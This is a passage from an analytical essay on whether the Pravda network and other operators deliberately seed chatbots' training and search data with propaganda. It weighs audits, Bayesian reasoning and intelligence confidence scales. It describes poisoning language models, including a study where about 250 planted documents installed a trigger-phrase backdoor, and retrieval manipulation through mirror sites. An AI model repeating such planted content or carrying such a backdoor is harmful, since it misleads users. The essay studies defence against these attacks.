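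Models also differ, and they change. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that Demos had tested GPT-4.1 Mini, which had since been retired and was available only to developers, not to people using ChatGPT. Mistral likewise said the study tested raw models rather than its ready-to-use agent, which has built-in reasoning and context scanning. These are reasonable objections to using the results as a description of what the public sees, though the companies have an obvious interest in making them. They carry less weight for Mistral's public chatbot, Le Chat. BB.lv's *Estonians Accuse Flagship European AI of Spreading Russian Propaganda* (2026) cites an April 2026 NewsGuard audit in which Le Chat repeated false claims 50% of the time in English and 56.6% in French, though those claims concerned Iran and China as well as Russia.

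For these reasons, we can't infer a trend from the table. The rise from 5% to 70% between October 2025 and October 2026 reflects changes in the questions and coding rules, so it doesn't show whether chatbots got worse. To measure a trend, an auditor would have to ask new models the old questions and code the answers the same way, and even then the old claims would have attracted more corrections in the meantime.

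### What the newer results add about voids and aims

In the Latvian study, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found hostile-state sources most often in answers about well-documented topics, which suggests that voids don't explain everything. This is probably because outlets such as TASS are large, old and widely linked, so they appear in Russian-language searches on almost any subject. Chatbots seem to use obscure sites that copy TASS only where there are few other sources. That would explain why the Pravda network does well in audits built from its own stories but made up only 1% of hostile citations in the Latvian study.

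That 1% matters to anyone deciding which sources to filter, because blocking Pravda completely would have left the other 99% in place. It is much weaker evidence of the Pravda operators' purpose. They may have tried to influence Latvian answers and lost out to better-known Russian sites, or they may never have thought about Latvian answers.

An audit that counts only links could also miss part of a network's influence. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers had to work out the sources from the text of the answers.

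GDI also ran a small experiment that comes closer to measuring influence. It asked Claude matched questions with and without a list of 191 sites to exclude. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim differed little, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other. GDI rightly says that the sample was too small to show a difference. If a larger test gave the same result, it would suggest that Claude could get the claims elsewhere, and that a site's appearance in the results is a poor measure of its effect on the answer.

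Demos goes furthest in linking its audit to an aim. Miller (2026), who co-wrote the report, summarises it in *AI Manipulation* and argues that the operation set up its pages for machines to retrieve. Models cited its content through 437 different links across a group of sites, which made one source look like many. The researchers also found that 98% of the pages they examined gave AI crawlers permission to extract unlimited text, and that the articles used many figures, few hedges and invented chains of attribution.

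Invented attribution is evidence of deceit, but it would fool journalists as well as models, and propaganda rarely hedges anyway. The 98% figure is probably weaker evidence than it seems, because it may describe a common page setting that places no limit on how much text a search engine can quote, which popular website plugins add automatically. We would need the same figure for ordinary campaign groups to know whether it is unusual. The late Wagner Group leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded the organisation in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so its original audience was human. It could easily have started targeting models since, but a 16.6% success rate can't show that it did.

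Nilsson-Julien quotes Miller as warning that the GEO industry's skills "could very easily be diverted" to hostile uses. I think that's true, but the claim is only about what someone could do.

### State media that reach models without trying

Text can influence a model even if nobody intended it to. The clearest example is the state media articles that Li and colleagues counted in the FineWeb training corpus. Similar text shifted a model's answers in their experiment, but governments had paid for news in their own languages, for their own citizens and for foreign readers, long before chatbots existed. The articles ended up in the corpus because they were plentiful, easy to copy and, in some languages, a large share of everything online.

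DFRLab's completion tests show the same thing for single articles, since Llama could reproduce a Chinese state broadcaster's press release apparently written for reporters covering a summit.

This gives investigators a baseline that they often leave out. If a model without web access repeats a Kremlin claim about Ukraine, it may have learned the claim from a Pravda site, from RT, from a Western newspaper quoting a Russian minister, or from a forum argument about it. Most of those texts would exist even if nobody in Russia had ever wanted to influence a language model. The Pravda network's share of the text is also small. DFRLab counted about 40,000 pages from its English-language site in a year of Common Crawl, whereas Li and colleagues found 58 million state media articles from many countries, even after removing repeats.

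Tests without web search can at least separate the effects of training from those of retrieval. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes a benchmark that Estonian researchers ran with Propastop, a volunteer group that tracks propaganda. They asked models in English, Estonian and Russian about Russian narratives, without external tools, and used another model to judge how well each answer countered the narrative. Anthropic's Claude models took six of the top ten places, led by Opus 4.7.

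The ranking is useful to someone choosing a model for an Estonian school, but it doesn't show why a model did badly. The model may have learned from a lot of Russian propaganda, or its developer may have spent less effort teaching it to challenge false premises. A model could also score well despite a training corpus full of propaganda. So even a test that isolates training can't show how much propaganda a model absorbed, let alone who published it and why.

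An investigator could still check a model's outputs for details that appeared on Pravda sites but not in state media, such as a translation error or an invented name. If the model reproduced them, the network's pages would be the likely source, which would be good evidence of influence through training. It would not show intent, because a model could also reproduce a distinctive misprint from a local newspaper that was not trying to groom it.

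### What poisoning experiments show

Researchers have also tested whether planting documents in a model's training data can change the model. In the best-known study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They mixed in documents that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever they saw a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

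This result makes small numbers of pages more worrying, so the billions of other pages in Common Crawl are not reason enough to dismiss 40,000 Pravda pages. But the researchers taught the models a new habit that nothing else in the data contradicted, triggered by a phrase that people would not normally type. Persuading a model that Ukraine runs secret weapons laboratories is a different task, because the model will also have learned from thousands of articles that deny it. The researchers also put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker has to get them past the crawler, the filters, the removal of duplicates and sometimes a rewriting step.

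Even a perfect demonstration that manipulation is feasible would be weak evidence that a particular publisher intended it. The demonstration would apply equally to every publisher on the web, so it can't distinguish those with an interest in influencing models from those without one. At most, it removes the argument that a publisher must be innocent because nobody would attempt something impossible. That argument was already weak, since people attempt impossible things fairly often, particularly when a client has paid them to try.

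The 250-document result may count slightly against the usual account of the Pravda network. An operator who understood it would carefully prepare a few hundred unusual documents. Publishing millions of translated news reports is more like what we'd expect from someone who hadn't read the research or wasn't thinking about training at all. But the network had been running for more than two years when the result came out in October 2025, so we can't infer from its original design how the operators would have responded to it.

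### Tests that would bear on aim

An investigator trying to establish intent should watch how the publisher reacts to changes in models, which ordinary audits don't track. The Pravda operators would have to be following chatbots to adapt to a change in them, whereas they can copy news automatically without knowing anything about chatbots.

The simplest version uses public archives. An investigator would first list events that affected AI systems and hardly anyone else, such as the launch of a new AI crawler or a chatbot's switch to a different search index, and write down how a publisher who cared about models would respond. They would then check saved copies of the Pravda sites' robots.txt files, sitemaps and page templates for those changes in the weeks after each event. Publishers can react this quickly, as some news sites did when they withdrew Perplexity's partial access in 2024.

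A comparison group is essential. TigerWeb's local Crimean news sites would be a good one, because they run on the same publishing system but have no obvious reason to target Western chatbots. A change that appeared on all of them at once would probably be a routine software update. Comparison with other pro-Russian aggregators would help to rule out a general trend among propagandists. The investigator should also exclude any change that would improve a site's ordinary Google ranking, although this may remove most of the interesting changes.

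If nothing changed after a dozen such events, I'd think it less likely that the operators pay close attention to models. I'd lower my estimate much less for the possibility that they set the system up once, hoped chatbots would absorb its content, and moved on.

A second test would compare the network's output with its sources. Alyukov and colleagues say that the sites translate pro-Kremlin material regardless of what Western media cover, and anyone with a few months of posts from the source Telegram channels could check this. If the software copies everything that mentions a given country, the choice of topics is not evidence of intent. If somebody is leaving out well-covered stories and favouring those that chatbots answer badly, that would be evidence of targeting, but it would not by itself show whether the target was chatbots or search engines, since narrow queries with little competition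 are attractive to anyone trying to manipulate either. To tell which, the investigator would need topics on which Google returns good sources and a chatbot doesn't, or the reverse.

The operators' decisions about which sites to keep are also informative. BB.lv cites NewsGuard's count of 370 websites in the network, of which 286 were active in April 2026. The other 84 may have just broken. But if chatbots had cited the surviving sites more often than the abandoned ones, and human traffic and search rankings didn't explain the difference, the operators may have been choosing sites by how often chatbots cited them. To check this, an investigator would need audit results from before the sites became inactive, which is a good reason for auditors to publish every link they collect as well as the percentages.

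AI companies could run the best test themselves. A company could randomly choose half of the Pravda sites that its chatbot cites and secretly stop the chatbot from retrieving them, while leaving ordinary search unchanged. An operator interested only in readers, Google rankings or the number of articles would have no way to notice. If the operators then moved content to new addresses or rewrote pages much more for the blocked sites than for the others, they must have been monitoring the chatbot's answers and cared about them. The company would have to continue the test and keep the list secret for many months, because whoever pays for the network may look at chatbots' answers only when the budget is due.

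## Combining the evidence and stating confidence

Nobody has published such an experiment, so anyone investigating the Pravda network has to combine several weak signs and tell readers how sure to be of the conclusion. US intelligence agencies have rules for stating how sure they are. Researchers who study influence operations have frameworks for combining evidence, but designed them mainly to identify who was responsible.

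### Probability and confidence

ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets rules for their analysts in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually called ICD 203. The directive lets analysts choose between two sets of words for how likely something is.

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
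| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Other scales assign different percentages to the same words. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) notes that the British government uses "unlikely" for 25–35%, so a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale but not on the British one. Investigators should therefore print the percentages next to the words.

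ODNI also asks analysts how confident they are in the basis for a judgement, which depends on their sources, their reasoning and how well they understand the subject. Confidence is different from probability. We can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, because we know how coins work. We might also estimate a 50% chance that a stranger had a particular motive while knowing almost nothing about them, so one new fact could change the estimate a lot. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

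The directive doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence. According to the National Intelligence University, agencies have used the terms inconsistently as a result. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) defines them, citing a 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iran. High confidence generally requires high-quality information, or a question that allows a solid judgement. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but not good enough, or not well enough corroborated, to support high confidence. Low confidence means the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated.

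ICD 203 applies equally to judgements about who ran an operation and why they ran it. It offers no method for establishing purpose, but three of its requirements would improve most writing on LLM grooming. Analysts must separate information from assumptions, assess plausible alternatives, and explain how a judgement differs from their earlier ones. Where appropriate, they should also name the findings that would change their current judgement.

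### Frameworks built to find the culprit

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as reducing uncertainty on tactical, operational and strategic levels. Roughly, analysts work out how the intruders got in, then what kind of operation it was, then who was responsible and why. This model includes purpose, but break-ins often leave better evidence of purpose than websites do. If intruders copy a company's engine designs and ignore everything else, investigators can see what they wanted, whereas a crawler may copy a public web page without the owner knowing.

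In *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, Pamment and Smith (2022) adapted this kind of work to propaganda. They sort evidence into technical (such as who owns a domain), behavioural (such as posting patterns) and contextual (the content and its political setting), and add a legal and ethical assessment. Each of these four can draw on open, company-held or classified sources, which gives a grid of 12 boxes.

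Motive and intent belong to the contextual evidence, which Pamment and Smith call "the most difficult part" to study because interpreting content is subjective. They define an influence operation as an organised attempt to achieve a specific effect on a target audience, so an analyst who has decided that something is an influence operation has already assumed some intent. Pamment and Smith's examples, such as polarising a debate or weakening people's will to vote, are all effects on people.

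Contextual evidence can help show what a message is for. An article that accuses Ukraine's president of corruption is presumably meant to make somebody believe it. But the operator could publish the same article for newspaper readers or chatbots, so its content is very weak evidence of which audience the operator had in mind.

The reasoning can also become circular. Pamment and Smith treat who benefits as a clue to who is responsible, and so does Microsoft. An investigator could decide that a network is Russian because its content serves Russia, and then that it targets AI because Russia would benefit from corrupting Western AI. The second conclusion needs evidence about this particular operation. EU DisinfoLab (2026) describes three sets of activity that differ in tactics, channels and focus, although the Social Design Agency in Moscow runs all of them, so even firmly identifying the operator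 would not establish the aim of each one.

*A Framework for Attribution of Information Influence Operations* (Palmertz, Isaksson and Pamment, 2025) updated the 2022 scheme for an EU project. Smith and colleagues then tested the original scheme on Russian campaigns, combining it with Jason Healey's scale of state responsibility for cyber attacks, which runs from states that prohibit an attack to states that carry it out. In their fullest example, a 2023 campaign about corruption in Ukraine, they found Telegram channels reposting the same material within one to three minutes. They concluded that the Russian state had shaped or coordinated the campaign, although they had no payment records or contracts.

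Healey's scale measures how far a government is responsible, not what it wanted. Piro's first work order for the Israeli account would score well on that scale because it documents a client and a payment, but it doesn't mention chatbots. Smith and colleagues inferred from the stories and their timing that the corruption campaign was meant to undermine trust in Ukrainian institutions and weaken foreign support. This method works much better for identifying an operation's political aims than its intended audience.

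Their treatment of confidence is less helpful. In a table comparing several scales, they match "high confidence" in Microsoft's scheme to scores of 60–79 out of 100, though Microsoft's paper gives no numbers. They then rate their conclusion about the corruption campaign as high confidence and explain this as a likelihood above 80%. This merges confidence with likelihood, which ICD 203 keeps separate, so a reader can't tell whether the evidence is good or the conclusion is merely probable.

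An investigator using even the best of these frameworks would still have too little evidence. *An Overview of Attribution in Cyberspace Influence Operations* (Saito, 2024) lists the difficulty of estimating intent among the limitations of working only from online sources. Nearly everyone outside the AI companies has studied the Pravda network this way.

### A worked example with invented figures

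Bayes' rule shows how far a set of signs should move an estimate. In its odds form, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. With several independent pieces of evidence, we multiply the odds of the claim by each ratio in turn.

Suppose the claim is that the operators of an imaginary network like Pravda aim, among other things, to influence language models. All the figures here are invented, including the starting odds of 1 to 4 (20%).

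| Finding | Probability if it is an aim | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | – | – | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Low traffic | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 | 0.32 | 24% |
| Poor usability | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.50 | 0.48 | 33% |
| Open crawler access | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.19 | 0.57 | 36% |

All three findings favour the claim, and the first and last are very probable if it is true. But they are also fairly probable if it is false, so together the findings raise the estimate only from 20% to 36%, which is still "unlikely" on the ICD 203 scale.

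The ratios are probably too high. If other misinformation sites are the right comparison, the ratio for open access is at most about 1.1, because most of those sites don't block AI crawlers either. Someone who thinks broken pages hinder crawlers as much as readers would give poor usability a ratio of 1, and the result would then be 28%.

The "not an aim" column also combines several rival explanations, and leaving one out can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose half of the column's probability belongs to operators who want readers and half to operators whose client pays by the article. If the probability of low traffic is 0.5 for the first group and 0.9 for the second, the average is the 0.7 in the table. An investigator who forgot about the paying client would use 0.5 and get a ratio of 1.8 instead of 1.29.

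### One fact counted twice

We can multiply the ratios only if each finding adds new information once we know the others. Low traffic and poor usability may overlap, because one neglectful owner could cause both and bad pages drive visitors away. If they amount to a single finding, we should use only one of their ratios. Using the larger gives odds of 0.25 × 1.5 × 1.19 = 0.45, or a probability of about 31%.

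The error grows with the length of the list. Ten signs with a ratio of 1.2 each would raise a probability of 20% to 61% if they were independent, but to 23% if they were all versions of one sign.

Smith and colleagues examined fondfbr.ru, the website of the Foundation to Battle Injustice, whose claims Demos later tested on chatbots. The site used a low-cost Russian registrar, a registration in the name of a "Private Person", a server shared with about 1,700 other websites, and free security certificates. Smith and colleagues say that none of these features proves anything alone, but that together, and with the site's known associations, they increase confidence that it belongs to a coordinated operation. However, anyone who wanted a cheap Russian website might easily end up with all four. Yevgeny Prigozhin set up the foundation, and that link is much better evidence than the four features.

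### One strong document, and the starting odds

Now suppose that instead of studying the sites, we find a contract with a clause promising to change chatbots' answers. If such a clause is 100 times more probable when influencing models is an aim than when it isn't, the odds become 0.25 × 100 = 25 to 1, or a probability of about 96%. The contract raises the odds far more than the three site features combined.

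The ratio of 100 also needs justification, because contractors sometimes add fashionable promises that neither side cares about. If that were common enough to reduce the ratio to 10, the same clause would give 71%. Evidence that the contractor did the work would then matter a great deal.

Failing to find documents that show the aim is also evidence against it, but how much depends on how likely we were to find them. Suppose an outsider would have a 5% chance of having seen such a document by now if the operator had the aim, and no chance otherwise. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 and lowers the 36% estimate to 35%. If the operator were a US firm that had to publish its contracts, the chance of seeing one might be 70%, and finding nothing would lower the 36% to 15%.

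The starting odds have a large effect whenever the evidence is weak.

| Probability before the evidence | After three site features | After removing the double count | After the contract clause alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 9% | 84% |
| 20% | 36% | 31% | 96% |
| 50% | 70% | 64% | 99% |
| 80% | 90% | 88% | 99.8% |

Two people who agree about every feature of the sites can still disagree about the sites' purpose, because one started with a 5% probability that they were meant to manipulate AI data and the other started with 80%. The contract brings their estimates much closer together. People who argue about Pravda's traffic or page design often disagree more fundamentally about how commonly Russian propagandists try to influence AI.

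Nobody has a good estimate of how often influence contractors aim to manipulate AI training or retrieval data. The Social Design Agency listed the "training" of AI platforms in its plan for 2026, while the services that OpenAI described in the Rybar pitch did not include it, but two contractors are far too few to establish a base rate. An investigator can at least state a starting estimate and show how the result changes with different ones.

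### What published wording claims

Three publications describe the intent behind the Pravda network in very different words, although no new document about its purpose appeared between them.

The American Sunlight Project wrote in February 2025 that the network "appears to be set up" to flood language models. It also wrote, in the same report, that the network "may have been" custom-built for this and that there is "abundant evidence" that it "may be engaged" in grooming. None of these phrases is on ODNI's scale. "Appears" suggests that the claim is more likely than not, while "may" is compatible with a 5% chance, so a reader can't tell how confident the researchers were. The evidence supports "may" but not quite "appears", because nearly every sign also fits a cheap aggregator that nobody maintains.

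The American Sunlight Project also cites as evidence the wider network's amplification of CopyCop, whose operators use language models to write articles. This evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because an operator who ignores chatbots is about as likely to copy stories from people who write with AI as one who wants to influence chatbots.

DFRLab wrote in April 2026 that the network is "almost certainly intended" to shape the responses of certain models. On ODNI's scale, "almost certainly" means 95–99%. DFRLab doesn't say that it uses this scale, so it may have meant something looser, but the phrase is extremely strong in ordinary usage too. With the invented ratios above, an analyst would need to start at about 89% to reach 95%, even with the double count included.

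The lab's audit includes caveats about presence and memorisation but none about intent. In February 2025 DFRLab described the network's aims as reaching a wider audience and getting around sanctions, and the later article doesn't explain why its view changed. ODNI would require its own analysts to explain such a change.

By contrast, Germani and Spitale (2025) write in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* that there is "currently no evidence" that Russian disinformation campaigns are specifically intended to groom models. Their study did not test this claim. They had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements that the models had written, and varied what each model was told about the source. Agreement was generally above 90% when the models had no source information, and fell when they were told that the writer was from China.

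That experiment doesn't test what a propagandist wants. It also provides little support for the paper's suggestion that models may resist grooming, because the researchers didn't expose the models to any planted text. Four models trained on much of the same web could agree and share the same errors.

"No evidence" is also too strong. Germani and Spitale cite NewsGuard's report on the Pravda network, which includes John Mark Dougan's remarks about changing AI. Those remarks are weak evidence about the Pravda operators, so "no direct evidence about the Pravda network's operators" would have been accurate. The word "specifically" may also mean that grooming is not the campaigns' only purpose, which is a much safer claim.

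### How the hedges disappeared

The American Sunlight Project's opening sentence starts with what the network "appears" to be for but ends with "has found", so a journalist in a hurry could report the purpose as a finding and omit the hedge.

Later writers stated the claim more strongly. Some headlines presented a suspected purpose as fact, as when The Washington Post wrote that Russia "seeds" chatbots with lies, or Meduza that the network flooded training data "to manipulate" them. CEDMO wrote that earlier studies "have shown" AI manipulation to be the primary objective, when it had only been suggested. The American Sunlight Project had named a different top objective.

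*TildeOpen LLM* explains how its developers filtered their own data and states without hedging that propaganda from Russian state-controlled media pollutes the web "and consequently LLM-based systems". This claim describes an effect, but a reader could easily take it as proof that somebody intended the pollution.

If five articles all rely on the American Sunlight Project's report, they provide one piece of evidence about intent, even though they can look like independent confirmation. Multiplying a likelihood ratio for each article would be the same mistake as counting neglect twice. Later writers are especially likely to repeat DFRLab's "almost certainly", because it comes from a respected lab and appears in an article with real measurements. They could cite the article's 40,000 archived pages as if those were the reason for its judgement about purpose.

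Research on influence operations had this problem before chatbots became a concern. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports on influence operations. Of these, 19 made their own attribution, 26 cited someone else's, and ten added their own evidence to an external one. Researchers often had good reason to rely on others, because platforms held technical data that they couldn't see. But nobody has pointed to private evidence behind the original claim about Pravda's purpose. An investigator who follows the citations back mostly finds the same websites, chatbot tests and conference remarks.

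Writers can avoid most of this by going back to the original source, keeping its verb, and describing the evidence behind its claim. If they think the evidence now supports a stronger claim, they should say what has changed.

### Grades for the three cases

The grades below use the ladder of claims, ODNI's probability words and Microsoft's definitions of confidence. They are judgements about the evidence available in early December 2026, not results from the invented example. Grades for what the publisher wanted treat influencing models as one of several aims.

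For the Pravda network, the publisher is whoever commissions the sites, and the grades for knowledge and aims cover the period since March 2025.

| Claim about Pravda | Probability | Confidence | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content is in the data | Almost certain | High | A check showing that the archived pages contain no article text |
| Models repeat it | Almost certain for retrieval | High | Company logs showing that chatbots listed the pages without using them |
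| The publisher knew this could happen | Very likely | Moderate | Evidence that the sites have run unattended since before the press coverage |
| The publisher wanted it to happen | Roughly even chance | Low | An instruction, invoice or series of chatbot tests by the operators |
| It was the main aim | Very unlikely | Low | A budget that puts AI ahead of search, readers and output |

The even chance is higher than the 31% in the example because a later period justifies a higher starting probability. By March 2025 the press had covered the idea of LLM grooming, and the Social Design Agency's plan shows that at least one Moscow contractor later thought it worth selling. With a starting probability of one in three instead of one in five, the example's evidence gives 47% after removing the double count. Confidence in this grade is low because somebody could reasonably start at one in ten, which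 would give 17%.

The claim that the operators built the Western sites for language models in 2023 deserves a lower grade, probably "very unlikely". They had used a nearly identical template before ChatGPT existed, and the war explains their choice of countries better than chatbots do. The claim that influencing models is their main aim must also get a lower grade than the claim that it is an aim at all. If there is a 50% chance that it is an aim, and a 25% chance that it is the main one if so, then the chance that it is the main aim is about 12%.

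For Clock Tower X, the contract allows much firmer grades.

| Claim about Clock Tower X | Probability | Confidence | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content is in the data | Almost certain | High | A check showing that the captures in Common Crawl are empty |
| Models repeat it | Very likely for retrieval | Moderate | Repeated tests in which chatbots list the sites but take nothing from them |
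| The publisher knew this could happen | Almost certain | High | Evidence that the published contract is not genuine |
| The publisher wanted it to happen | Almost certain | High | Proof that the GPT clause was sales talk and that the reported AI experiment never took place |
| It was the main aim | Unlikely | Moderate | Payments tied to chatbot citations, or accounts showing that most of the work went into the websites |

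The contract's promise about GPT conversations is strong evidence alone, and the firm's websites, its simulated AI platform and Brad Parscale's confirmation all support it. These items are not fully independent, because Parscale's team is behind each of them, but together they make it hard to believe that the promise was empty. Whether this was the main aim is less certain. Most of the known spending went to text messages, media placement, polling and advertising, but a client can still value a low-cost activity most, so confidence on this point is only moderate.

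The Hanover Institute falls between the other two on the intent of its publisher, meaning Piro and the people it hired for the site.

| Claim about Hanover | Probability | Confidence | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content is in the data | Very likely for search indexes | Moderate | A search showing that Google and other engines have not indexed the reports |
| Models repeat it | Roughly even chance | Low | Repeatable answers that cite the site, or a large test that finds none |
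| The publisher knew this could happen | Almost certain | High | Evidence that Piro's AI specialists had no contact with the site |
| The publisher wanted it to happen | Very likely | Moderate | Records showing that Hai Tran, the founder of Res, worked on something else |
| It was the main aim | Roughly even chance | Low | The task list for the site, with the targets that Piro promised its client |

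The second grade is little more than a guess, because the evidence about Hanover mostly concerns how the site was built and who paid for it, not what chatbots have done with it. The case for intent rests largely on Piro's decision to hire the founder of a company that sells AI citations, and on the presence of that company's standard file on the site. The filings don't connect Tran to Hanover by name, so a single invoice could raise the grade for intent to "almost certain" or lower it sharply.

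The source of Tran's fee might also settle whether chatbots were the main target. Tran, a specialist in AI citations, was paid $50,000. That is half of the $100,000 order that seems to match the site, but only 5% of the whole $1 million account. The published filings don't show which of the two the fee came from.

### A model finding

A published finding doesn't need the whole calculation. It should state the facts separately from the judgement, keep probability and confidence in different sentences, name the main rivals, and tell readers what would change the conclusion. For the Pravda network, it could read:

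Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site by November 2025, and several chatbots have cited the network's articles. We judge there is a roughly even chance (45–55%) that, since March 2025, whoever commissions the sites has had influencing chatbots as one of their aims. We have low confidence in this judgement because we have no document stating the sites' purpose, and most of their features are also common on neglected or search-driven sites. The operators may instead want search traffic, or a client may be paying them for the volume they publish. We would raise our estimate sharply if we found instructions or repeated tests that mention chatbots, and lower it if we found a full work plan with targets for visits and links but none for chatbots.

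## Which decisions require proof of intent

A roughly even chance that the Pravda operators want to influence chatbots is too low to support a public accusation. A developer can still remove their pages, because it has other grounds for doing so.

How sure a decision-maker should be depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, F the cost of acting on it if it is false, and M the cost of failing to act if it is true. Acting has the lower expected cost when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or

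p > F / (F + M).

If a false accusation would do nine times as much harm as failing to make a true one, we should accuse only when the probability of intent is above 90%. If failing to act would do twice as much harm as acting wrongly, 33% is enough. These ratios are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones. Low confidence in the probability estimate also matters, because someone who can wait may prefer to look for more evidence first.

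The decision also has to depend on the claim, and few decisions depend on whether a publisher had language models in mind.

| Decision | What the decision-maker has to establish | Does an aim to influence models matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing pages from a training corpus | Poor quality, origin or legal status | No |
| Excluding or labelling a source in retrieval | Unreliability, or who runs the site | Only for predicting how the operator will react |
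| Removing accounts for coordinated deception | Accounts that work together and hide who runs them | Rarely |
| EU sanctions over Russian destabilisation | Support for Russian government actions that threaten stability or security | No |
| Enforcing FARA | Undisclosed work for a foreign principal | No |
| Accusing a publisher of LLM grooming | The aim itself | Yes |
| A criminal or civil case | Whatever the law in question requires | Only if the law makes that purpose an element |

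### Filtering a training corpus

The Latvian company Tilde filtered its data in two ways when it built TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages. It removed whole domains, including some on public blacklists and some that it describes as sanctioned under EU law, among them the Pravda network. It then used software to sort the remaining Russian-language documents into 200 groups by topic, and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This step removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

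*TildeOpen LLM* gives two reasons for treating Russian text so strictly. The first is that the Pravda network exists mainly to flood training data, a claim the evidence doesn't support. The second is that Russian law punishes public opposition to the war with up to 15 years in prison and effectively outlaws disagreement with the state's position on LGBT rights, so Russian web pages on these subjects mostly give one side. The second reason is sufficient on its own, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone in Russia intended to influence language models.

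The topic filter doesn't distinguish propaganda from other writing on the same subject, so it can also remove valuable text. An exiled newspaper's report on the war, a historian's article about Napoleon, or a post by a gay Russian whose views the law suppresses could end up in a deleted group. Tilde's developers accept that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, such as that found in forum discussions. If the deleted documents were of average length, they contained about four billion tokens (the pieces of words that models process), which is more than the corpus has in Macedonian.

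The filter's effect is also unclear. The developers did not train comparison models, which would have cost too much, and they did not test for political bias. They warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda.

The paper calls compliance with the domain restrictions "a legal obligation and not a research decision", which is doubtful for the Pravda sites. The EU regulations it cites restrict the broadcast and distribution of content from certain state-controlled outlets. The measure against TigerWeb is an asset freeze, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU sanctions nine Russians and six entities for hybrid threats* (2025). Neither obviously governs what a developer must leave out of a training corpus. Tilde could have removed the sites simply because automated copies of Russian state media are a poor source.

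Origin alone is a crude test, though, because a rule against all state-funded media would also remove the independent public broadcasters that supply many of FineWeb's Scottish Gaelic pages.

### Exclusion lists in retrieval

GDI proposes a regularly updated list of sites for chatbots to ignore when they search. In one passage, it describes these as sites "attributed to known malicious state actors", so listing a site requires evidence of who runs it. Another passage refers to sites "attempting to plant hostile narratives in LLM responses", which would require evidence of intent. The first description is a much better basis for a list because a developer can defend each entry without guessing at motives.

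A list of domains is easy to get around. RT registered a mirror site, swentr.site, in March 2022, the month the EU first sanctioned it. DFRLab found in April 2026 that people throughout the EU could still open the mirror, although several internet providers blocked rt.com. Other sites also reprint the material. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reported in its account of ISD's research that in three languages ChatGPT cited an RT article from an Azerbaijani website alongside reputable media. In GDI's own small test, excluding the listed sites hardly changed how often Claude agreed with the claims.

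Sanctions status lets a developer point to a public decision, so it seems a safer criterion, but official lists contain mistakes. *Copy-paste from Brussels* (Lyndell, Panov and colleagues, 2026) examined a large EU package from October 2026, separate from the measures against TigerWeb. The package used two stock phrases to justify 1,569 listings, and it included companies that had closed long ago and actors under their stage names. A developer who imports such a list will repeat its errors, and a stock phrase gives them little to check.

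With private lists, the problem is that people dispute their makers' right to compile them. According to the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), the US government banned GDI's chief executive, Clare Melford, from travelling to the country under an immigration policy that a federal court has since stayed. A developer who adopts GDI's list would be drawn into that dispute.

Labelling is often better than exclusion. GDI itself says that citing a sanctioned site need not be a problem if the chatbot names the source and puts the claim in context. Labelling a source by mistake also does less damage than excluding it by mistake, because the reader can still see the source and judge it.

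### The EU's stated reasons for sanctions

In July 2025 the EU froze the assets of TigerWeb and its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, without explaining what the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, is for. The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Regulation implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2642 concerning restrictive measures* (2025) gives as the reason that TigerWeb operates Portal Kombat, which "disseminates pro-Russian content and targets several Western countries, including France". Neither entry mentions language models, chatbots or search engines.

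By then, the American Sunlight Project's report was more than four months old and the grooming claim was well known. EU governments didn't need the claim to impose sanctions, so its omission is only weak evidence that they doubted it. The sanctions cover anyone who supports Russian government actions that threaten stability or security, including through coordinated information manipulation. An attempt to manipulate human readers is enough to qualify.

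The entries also don't establish who commissions the sites. They state that TigerWeb is involved in carrying out Russian government policy, but they don't identify a client or mention any payment.

The same regulation lists the Foundation to Battle Injustice, for campaigns such as one accusing French soldiers of kidnapping children in Niger. It also lists the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, the Moscow organisation linked to John Mark Dougan's sites. That entry mentions AI, but as a tool for making deepfake videos. When the EU listed Dougan in December 2025, the Council of the EU (2025) again cited AI-generated deepfakes and suggested that he received Russian support to influence elections and public debate. Dougan had said publicly that he and his allies could change "worldwide AI", so his case was the most obvious place to raise the manipulation of AI systems.

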